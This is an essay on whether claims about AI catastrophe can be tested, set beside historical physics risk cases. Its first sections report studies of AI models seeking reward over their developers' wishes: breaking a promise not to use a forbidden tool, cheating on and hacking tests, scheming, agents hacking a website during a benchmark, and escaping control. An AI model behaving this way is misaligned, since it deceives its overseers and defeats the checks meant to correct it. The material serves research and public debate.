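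Yudkowsky's record on the behaviour of AI is harder to judge. According to the Mechanize founders, he and Soares did not predict that systems as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly. Some of his supporters credit him with predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in how people score them. But a commenter under the repost pointed out that researchers had seen this before he wrote about friendly AI. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for moving towards a goal and lost none for moving away, so it rode in circles.

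### Whom a model tries to please

Developers now train language models with a long stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which it has learned.

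Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader. To measure this, they changed those beliefs by training the model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that describe what the grader rewards. Simply telling the model what the grader rewards would not work well, because a capable model may recognize the statement as a test.

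At first, they gave models a belief about only one party, and the results were misleading. A model that learned that the grader likes a certain style of code might adopt it because it assumes users like it too. They therefore made two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style *f* and the developer prefers the opposite style, and in the other copy's documents the preferences are swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

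gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the developer prefers it.

If the model follows the grader, the gap is positive. The researchers repeated the comparison, replacing the developer with users or with an invented European law.

They applied this to several copies of OpenAI's o3 that the company had saved at different points in a training run for capability, without safety training. On coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the later copies followed the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the law, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone.

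The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a more serious test. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, it is the other way round. These are the shares of about 300 trials in which the model broke its promise:

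| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early copy and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late copy.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. The gap for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

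The main result is limited because these copies of o3 were not the product that OpenAI released, and nearly all the tests involved coding. The invented documents might also favour one party for some reason the researchers overlooked. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post from 4 December, reports an attempt to repeat the experiment that did not find the effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 is small and probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the effect may need more training, or it may be specific to OpenAI's methods.

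The result partly supports both sides. It supports Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that training for one thing can produce a model that pursues another. But they also say that what an AI ends up wanting will be practically impossible to predict, and reward-seeking, which researchers had warned about for years, is among the most predictable wrong aims. The Mechanize founders name cheating for reward as one of the plausible risks because it has precedents. But their confidence in fixing problems one at a time looks less justified, because a reward-seeking model that can predict what its graders want will appear to be fixed.

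### A theory that makes a prediction

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking after it had appeared. A theory of it would let researchers predict which kinds of training cause it. Biologists have had an equation for a similar problem since 1970, when George Price described how natural selection changes the average of any trait, including one that does nothing for survival but happens to accompany one that does. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for language models:

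change in *T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* measures how strongly one answer shows the trait, *T* is the average of *s* over all the model's answers, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step changes the probability of an answer. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

For example, suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 per cent of its attempts, and that these attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time while the others succeed 40 per cent of the time. Each training step makes every successful attempt 10 per cent more likely relative to the failures. After one step, the model thinks about its grader in only 10.2 per cent of attempts. But if the success rates stay the same, the share rises to 43 per cent after 100 steps and 83 per cent after 200, even though training never directly rewarded thinking about the grader.

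Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice sums, each with a hint from the user, and earned a reward only for correct answers. When at least half of the hints in training were right, it followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. A model that is bad at sums does better by following such hints than by guessing among four options, which is right only a quarter of the time. The equation closely matched the rise in following wrong hints at each stage.

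However, the equation is true by definition, so the experiment tested only whether researchers can estimate its terms from a sample of answers. They can calculate *ω* only after the training step, because they need the resulting model. The equation is therefore useful for recording what changed during a training run, but it can't predict how the run will go.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a related framework that does yield a prediction. If developers use more varied tasks but the same total computation, training should favour strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts. With 10 kinds of task, it gets 1,000 attempts to learn the tricks of each kind, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only 10. In both cases, it can use all 10,000 attempts to practise working out what the grader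 rewards, because that helps on every task.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reaches the same result with a toy model. In the model, even a very rare habit of thinking about reward comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post also assumes that practice without such thinking doesn't help the AI when it does think about reward, and describes this assumption as probably unrealistic. A reader objected that arithmetic is also useful on many tasks and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. Varied training might therefore mostly produce broad competence.

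Researchers could check this prediction now by training copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task with the same computation and measuring the gap in each. If the gap doesn't grow with the number of kinds of task, the framework or one of its assumptions is wrong. The Mechanize founders asked for this kind of prediction about present systems, although this one comes from Apollo Research and not from the book. It also concerns a less dangerous aim than the book does. Redwood Research distinguishes models that simply want to score well from schemers, which seek a good score only to protect some long-term aim. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning about when to stop pleasing the grader. A schemer that never uses that reasoning in training may lose it.

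### Will the next model be the same?

A result from a current model is evidence about a later one only if the same causes operate in both, and researchers can't yet reliably predict how far a trait will spread even within one model. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments with opposite results. In 2025, Owain Evans and his colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it became broadly malicious. It advised a bored user to try expired medicines and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated and hacked freely in tests. But it refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers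 made it clear that a grader was scoring the answer.

Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and fairness into a model's usual reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. This is some evidence against the view that training can create good behaviour only in narrow areas. However, some of the tests measured deception and cheating, and the model might have improved on those by getting better at recognizing what testers want.

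The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist has proposed that reflexes, such as a habit of writing clickbait, carry over from training to ordinary use, but long plans do not, because they make sense only when there is a score to win. One such plan was made in 2026 by OpenAI's agents, to hack the website Hugging Face during a benchmark. If he is right, this cheating is less alarming than it looks. But his rule, which Astral Codex Ten also describes, is based largely on his everyday use of two models, and a later model might treat a company's sales target or a government's order as a score to win.

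Findings about what AI can do also go out of date quickly, and may do so before other researchers have repeated them. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When the researchers tried to study tools from late 2025, the design broke down, according to Planned Obsolescence, because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on rather than risk having to do their normal tasks without AI.

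### An attempt to find a deciding question

People who disagree about the distant future may also disagree about the next few years, and those nearer predictions can be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such disagreements among 22 people in a project published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. One group consisted of worried experts in AI or its risks, and the other of sceptics, mainly superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). The two groups read the same material, argued with each other for weeks, and looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds.

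At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the typical sceptic at 0.12 per cent. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

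Some invented numbers show how the answer to a question about a dangerous ability can fail to narrow a disagreement about risk. Suppose a worried participant thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that METR says yes, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 35 per cent after a yes and 10 per cent after a no. The average is 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 10 = 20 per cent. A sceptic thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of a yes, and would put the risk at 0.3 per cent after a yes and 0.1 per cent after a no, which averages 0.12 per cent. If METR says yes, the sceptic's estimate more than doubles, but the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 35. They disagree much more about what a dangerous ability would lead to than about whether it will appear.

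Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern among podcast guests, who differed mainly over causes and forecasts. They also found that speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, which prevents anyone else from looking for ways to test those premises.

The groups were closer on a longer timescale. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. So the sceptics also thought AI could be disastrous, and much of the disagreement was about how soon. Questions that can be answered by 2030 provide little evidence about what will happen by 2500.

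METR's question is still open. In August 2025, METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be capable of this kind of escape. Højmark and colleagues mention that in 2026 METR recorded a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Cheating on a test is far easier than surviving on stolen computers, so this result doesn't show whether the model could escape.

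Some questions from the institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, have closed. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and experts in the field had given 8.6 per cent. Yudkowsky had given more than 16 per cent, so the AI's success favours him over both groups, and over the superforecasters by about seven to one. But the institute found no relation between how well people had done on such short-term questions and how high they put the risk of extinction, so the scores are little help in deciding whom to trust about extinction.

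### Two scenarios and a freelance test

Two works from April 2025 became the standard statements of fast and slow progress. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations are slow to adopt new technology.

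*AI 2027* gives dates that readers will soon be able to check. In its scenario, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027. But when it was published, its authors considered 2027 only the most likely single year, and they thought it about as likely as not that these events would come later. If no such AI arrives by that date, this would count against the scenario, but only slightly against their view that superintelligence is near.

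In November 2025, the two sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody has solved the problem of alignment, and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure. They also agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do everything the best human experts can, and that such a system would not be normal if it came soon. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept in advance that strong AGI within a few years would refute their view. But both sides expected most existing benchmarks to be largely solved soon, so a high score on a benchmark would not show which of them is right.

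The Remote Labor Index is a harder benchmark than most. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work, using the freelancer's work for comparison. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

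Rival forecasters could have used this as a test. Suppose one had said in October 2025 that an agent had a 10 per cent chance of passing 30 per cent by the end of 2026, and another had put the chance at 60 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster gets (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and the second gets (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. One question is weak evidence of skill, but a forecaster who is merely lucky would probably fall behind over fifty questions.

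The new figure is evidence against the view that AI would be useless for paid work for many years. It counts less strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they distinguish what a system can do in a test from how fast people adopt it, and the index leaves out much of a freelancer's job, such as finding clients and dealing with their changes of mind. Their account of slow adoption could be tested against the share of freelance spending that goes to work done by AI. If that share also rose from almost nothing to 40 per cent within a year or two, it would be strong evidence against their account.

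Neither number is evidence of what an AI wants, which is the main dispute between the Mechanize founders and Yudkowsky and Soares. A better test would measure how far newly released models, after all their safety training, side with the grader in Højmark and colleagues' experiment. If the Mechanize founders are right that developers can fix such problems one at a time, this tendency should weaken from one generation to the next and stay weak on new kinds of task. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it should persist or return whenever the tasks change. A defender of the book could still attribute a decline to cleverer models hiding their preferences, so both sides would need to agree beforehand whether to allow that explanation.

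## What can be decided when neither proof nor test is available?

Experiments on successive generations of models will take years, and meanwhile governments and companies have to decide how to treat systems that nobody has built. Physicists have also had to judge, several times, whether something was possible or safe before anyone could try it. Three of these cases are well documented.

### Moonshine

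In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told the British Association that hopes of getting energy from split atoms were "moonshine" (Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom*, 1933). He had a good reason. Physicists in his laboratory could split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and each split released far more energy than the proton had carried. But nearly all the protons missed, so the experiment used much more energy than it produced.

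The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was thinking about this remark as he walked through London that autumn, and he saw a way round the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split nucleus could split two more. After 80 doublings more than 10²⁴ nuclei would have split, about as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium, and nobody would have had to fire anything after the first neutron. Rutherford's reasoning was correct for a machine that supplies every projectile from outside, but he had not considered any other kind. (In some versions of the quotation he speaks only of the means and knowledge then available, and in that case he was right.)

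When Szilard filed his patent application in 1934, he did not know of an element that could sustain a chain reaction. The application relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed and on a reaction in beryllium that absorbs energy instead of releasing it. A reader at the time had fair grounds for dismissing it. The element he needed turned out to be uranium, after chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that neutrons split it.

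*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a conversation early the next year between the physicists Isidor Rabi and Enrico Fermi. Rabi asked Fermi what he thought of a chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant it was a remote possibility. When Rabi asked how remote, Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. The two men may have agreed about the physics and disagreed only about whether to call a 10 per cent chance remote.

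People who worry about AI like this episode, but it also supports the sceptics. A government that took Szilard seriously in 1934 would not have known what to regulate, and might have started with beryllium. Szilard himself benefited more from worrying early, because he had already thought about how a reactor might work when the news about uranium came. By August 1939 he and Einstein had written to warn President Roosevelt.

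### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, releasing heat that could fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). They also considered whether the hydrogen in the oceans might fuse, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking "the final curtain on mankind".

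Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was very low, and the project continued. In 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the full argument in a secret report. They asked whether air at any temperature could produce energy faster than it lost it. If it couldn't, a nuclear reaction in the air would die out wherever it started.

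For each nitrogen nucleus, the energy gained per second is

gain = ½*N*⟨*σv*⟩*Q*.

*N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. The cross section *σ* is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, *v* is their relative speed, and the angle brackets mean an average. *Q* is the energy that one fusion releases, and it is halved because each fusion uses up two nuclei. Nobody had measured *σ* for nitrogen, so the three men assumed that every pair of nuclei that touched would fuse, which made *σ* the full size of the nuclei, 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. For *Q* they used 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium. Physicists also express very high temperatures in MeV, and 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature *v* averages about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second,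 so the gain is about 1.3 million MeV per second.

The loss comes from electrons. Hot nuclei share their energy with the electrons around them, which give off X-rays as they change direction, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. Konopinski and his colleagues found that the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, shrinks as the air gets hotter and is only about 1.6 just above 10 MeV.

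That margin would be thin if a bomb could heat the air to 10 MeV, but a real bomb heats it only to a few million degrees, which is tens of thousands of times lower. The report estimated that reaching the dangerous temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, about the size of a three-storey house. In a fireball that large, the X-rays would also hit electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

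Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed for a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way than the one they had analysed. They also wrote that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made further work highly desirable. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen fuses. For security reasons nobody told Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who took the measurements, what they were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed, but the measurements came several years after the bomb.

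### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was due to start in 2008. According to some theories with extra dimensions of space, its collisions could produce microscopic black holes. A few critics feared that one might settle inside the Earth and consume it. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with a series of arguments, each of which matters only if the one before it fails.

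They began with the reasons for thinking such a black hole would vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes radiate away their mass, and one this small should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. More generally, if two ordinary particles can combine into a black hole, quantum mechanics also allows the black hole to turn back into ordinary particles.

Even if all of that is wrong and the black holes are stable, the Earth's survival is still evidence against dangerous ones that keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth's atmosphere with more energy than the collider can reach, so they would have been making the same black holes for billions of years. Most of these would start with a charge, and a charged one would stop inside the Earth even at nearly the speed of light. The evidence doesn't cover black holes without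 a charge, because those made by cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth, while a few of those from the collider might be slow enough to stay.

Suppose the black holes are stable and also lose their charge. The danger then depends on how gravity behaves over short distances. In the theories that permit these black holes, gravity is much stronger than usual below some crossover distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a black hole would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes produced by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even the fastest ones, but astronomers see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide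 a further check.

Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure of a number, they chose the value that made the danger look worst, assuming the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

### When the safety argument is wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put the chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. It is hard to be that sure of anything, including one's own arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this thought into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

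P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument holds. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and that the chance of catastrophe in that case is also one in a thousand. The formula gives

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total, but having somebody else check it might.

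One in a thousand is not an especially harsh estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one and ten in every thousand biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also discuss the safety case for an earlier American collider, which took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent. The case did contain a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could not have observed anything else. The white dwarfs are better evidence in this respect, because people would still be here to notice if they were missing.

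Physicists also made a serious error in a calculation for a hydrogen bomb. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to four to eight million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million. They had counted on only one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, to contribute. But neutrons in the explosion also turned the other kind, lithium-7, into tritium, which fuses readily. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

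In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) is glad that physicists were wrong about lithium and right about nitrogen. An overlooked lithium reaction made the explosion about two and a half times as large as the six million tons he gives as the expected yield. The safety factor for nitrogen fell as low as 1.6, so an overlooked reaction on the same scale would have used up that margin, though only at a temperature that no bomb could reach. Konopinski's team exaggerated each quantity they knew about to guard against errors in it, but this could not protect them against a reaction that nobody had thought to include. The large gap between the temperatures of real bombs and the dangerous temperature was therefore very important.

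The formula has a weak point of its own. Nobody knows P(*X*|not *A*), and the answer depends almost entirely on it. Here are the results if the other two numbers stay the same:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

A defender of the collider can say that the bottom row is right, because a mistake in a proof of safety does not create a danger. Crossing a road on a particular day, for example, is usually safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that such a low value also needs an argument. For illustration, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider and that the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15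 per cent, and they thought nobody had shown that it was.

Critics also objected that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also say that a second, independent argument helps a great deal, because if each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, both fail only once in a million cases. Giddings and Mangano's layers are strong for this reason, although they are not fully independent, since the same two people wrote them all and some share assumptions about cosmic rays.

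CERN started the collider, and no disaster followed. That was the likely result whether the risk was one in a thousand or 10⁻⁴⁰, so it does little to show who was right about the formula.

### Who gains from the lack of a theory

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the percentage chance of losing control of their systems, as physicists calculated the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He says in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* that it isn't enough for companies to feel good about their systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls the chance of losing control the Compton constant, after an apocryphal story that Compton put the bomb's risk of igniting the atmosphere below three in 100,000. The paper proposes to estimate the constant from how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones,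 and notes that the risk accumulates if people take it repeatedly. For example, if each new system has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that none of 100 systems escapes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.

Probably no one could make this calculation now. Konopinski's team did not know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they had good reason to treat the size of the nucleus as an upper limit. Giddings and Mangano did not know whether Hawking was right, but cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions on stars that survived. Nobody has a comparable upper limit on what a more capable AI system could do, or evidence from past exposure to one.

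The nearest equivalent is an argument that a particular system is too weak to be dangerous, as METR argued in 2025 about GPT-5's ability to escape. This can be a good argument, and it resembles the observation that bombs were far too small to heat the air to 10 MeV. But each new model needs a new argument, with a smaller margin each time, and no known law gives the test score at which the danger begins.

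Some sceptics think the absence of such laws is a reason to keep these fears out of policy. Without laws to rule any out, people can describe any number of catastrophes and have no way to rank them. Precautions also harm people. An essay in Persuasion that opposes a treaty to ban superintelligence suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and asking which is more plausible. AI might help design a deadly virus, but it might also help design a vaccine against all such viruses, or help deal with an asteroid or a collapse of the food supply. If both outcomes are guesses, a ban is as much of a gamble as going ahead. The sceptics can also point to Szilard's beryllium as a reason to wait until somebody knows how the danger would work.

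Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes a more moderate case. It accepts that building a superintelligence would be extremely risky while misalignment remains unsolved, but argues that officials with limited money and attention should deal with more urgent harms first. This argument depends on a forecast that there is plenty of time, which Brookings made in July 2025 because it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was choosing experiments more efficiently than human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. Anyone who still wants to wait therefore needs a new reason to think there is time, and should say in advance what would make them stop waiting.

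Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of laws. Häggström thinks it rules out the kind of reassurance physicists could give about the collider. The philosopher Huw Price agrees. He argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Courts set a high standard of proof for the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price thinks people who want to set aside the risk of extinction should face a high standard for a similar reason.

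He also argues that people don't need a well-founded probability to act on a risk. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, and argued for hours against launching. Managers overruled them, and the next day the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had cited a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put it at about one in 100. Neither group had a large sample of flights. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, a rate of about one in 68, which is far closer to the engineers' rough estimate than to the managers' figure.

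A sceptic can reply that the engineers had inspected seals from earlier flights and found the worst damage after a cold launch, whereas nobody has inspected a superintelligence. Price's advice to listen to experts is also harder to apply when the experts disagree. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fear that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". UnHerd compares them with the physicists who disagreed about atomic energy before 1933. It argues that a layperson who can't tell which expert is right should be uncertain, and that uncertainty about whether the world might end is frightening. That is fair, but Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy is famous because it turned out to be wrong. Experts who dismiss a claim are sometimes right, as physicists were in 1989 when they rejected two chemists' announcement that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a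 jar at room temperature.

Another problem is what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If the size of a disaster can outweigh any improbability, anyone can stop any project by inventing a big enough one. Price accepts this objection in general but says it does not apply here, because the probabilities that AI researchers give are far from tiny. Sceptics can answer that nobody derived those probabilities from anything. Price thinks people only ever have rough expert judgments in such cases, and that doing nothing is also a choice that relies on such judgments.

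The formula for flawed arguments applies to both high and low estimates of risk. Suppose one person's argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent and another's puts it at one in a million. Both accept a 30 per cent chance that their own argument is unsound, in which case they would put the risk at 10 per cent. The first should then believe the risk is 72 per cent (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.1), and the second 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but without tested laws it is hard to justify a chance of error much below 30 per cent, so extreme confidence in either direction is difficult to defend.

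### What a precaution is worth

People do not have to agree on a probability to agree on a decision. Suppose a precaution would cost the equivalent of *C* lives, for example by delaying new medicines, and would remove a fraction *f* of a risk *p* to all eight billion people alive. If we count only expected lives, it is worth taking when *p* × *f* × 8 billion is larger than *C*, or when

*p* > *C*/(*f* × 8 billion).

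A precaution that would remove a tenth of the risk but lead to 1,000 deaths is worth taking if *p* is above about one in 800,000. If it would lead to ten million deaths, *p* has to be above 1.25 per cent. The typical sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent, and the typical worried participant put it at 20 per cent. If we treat those figures as risks to everyone alive, both should accept the first precaution, which might be paying for independent tests of new models. They should disagree about the second, which might be a long halt to all research. More evidence about *p* would help them decide on the halt, but they could arrange the tests now.

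This calculation leaves out future generations and the disasters that AI might prevent. Counting the first would favour caution, and counting the second would favour going ahead. The fraction *f* is also as uncertain as *p*. A test that developers learn to satisfy might remove none of the risk, and a halt in one country might only move the work to another. In 1942 the Americans were building their bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Stopping would have removed the risk of their own bomb igniting the air, but a German bomb would have carried the same risk.
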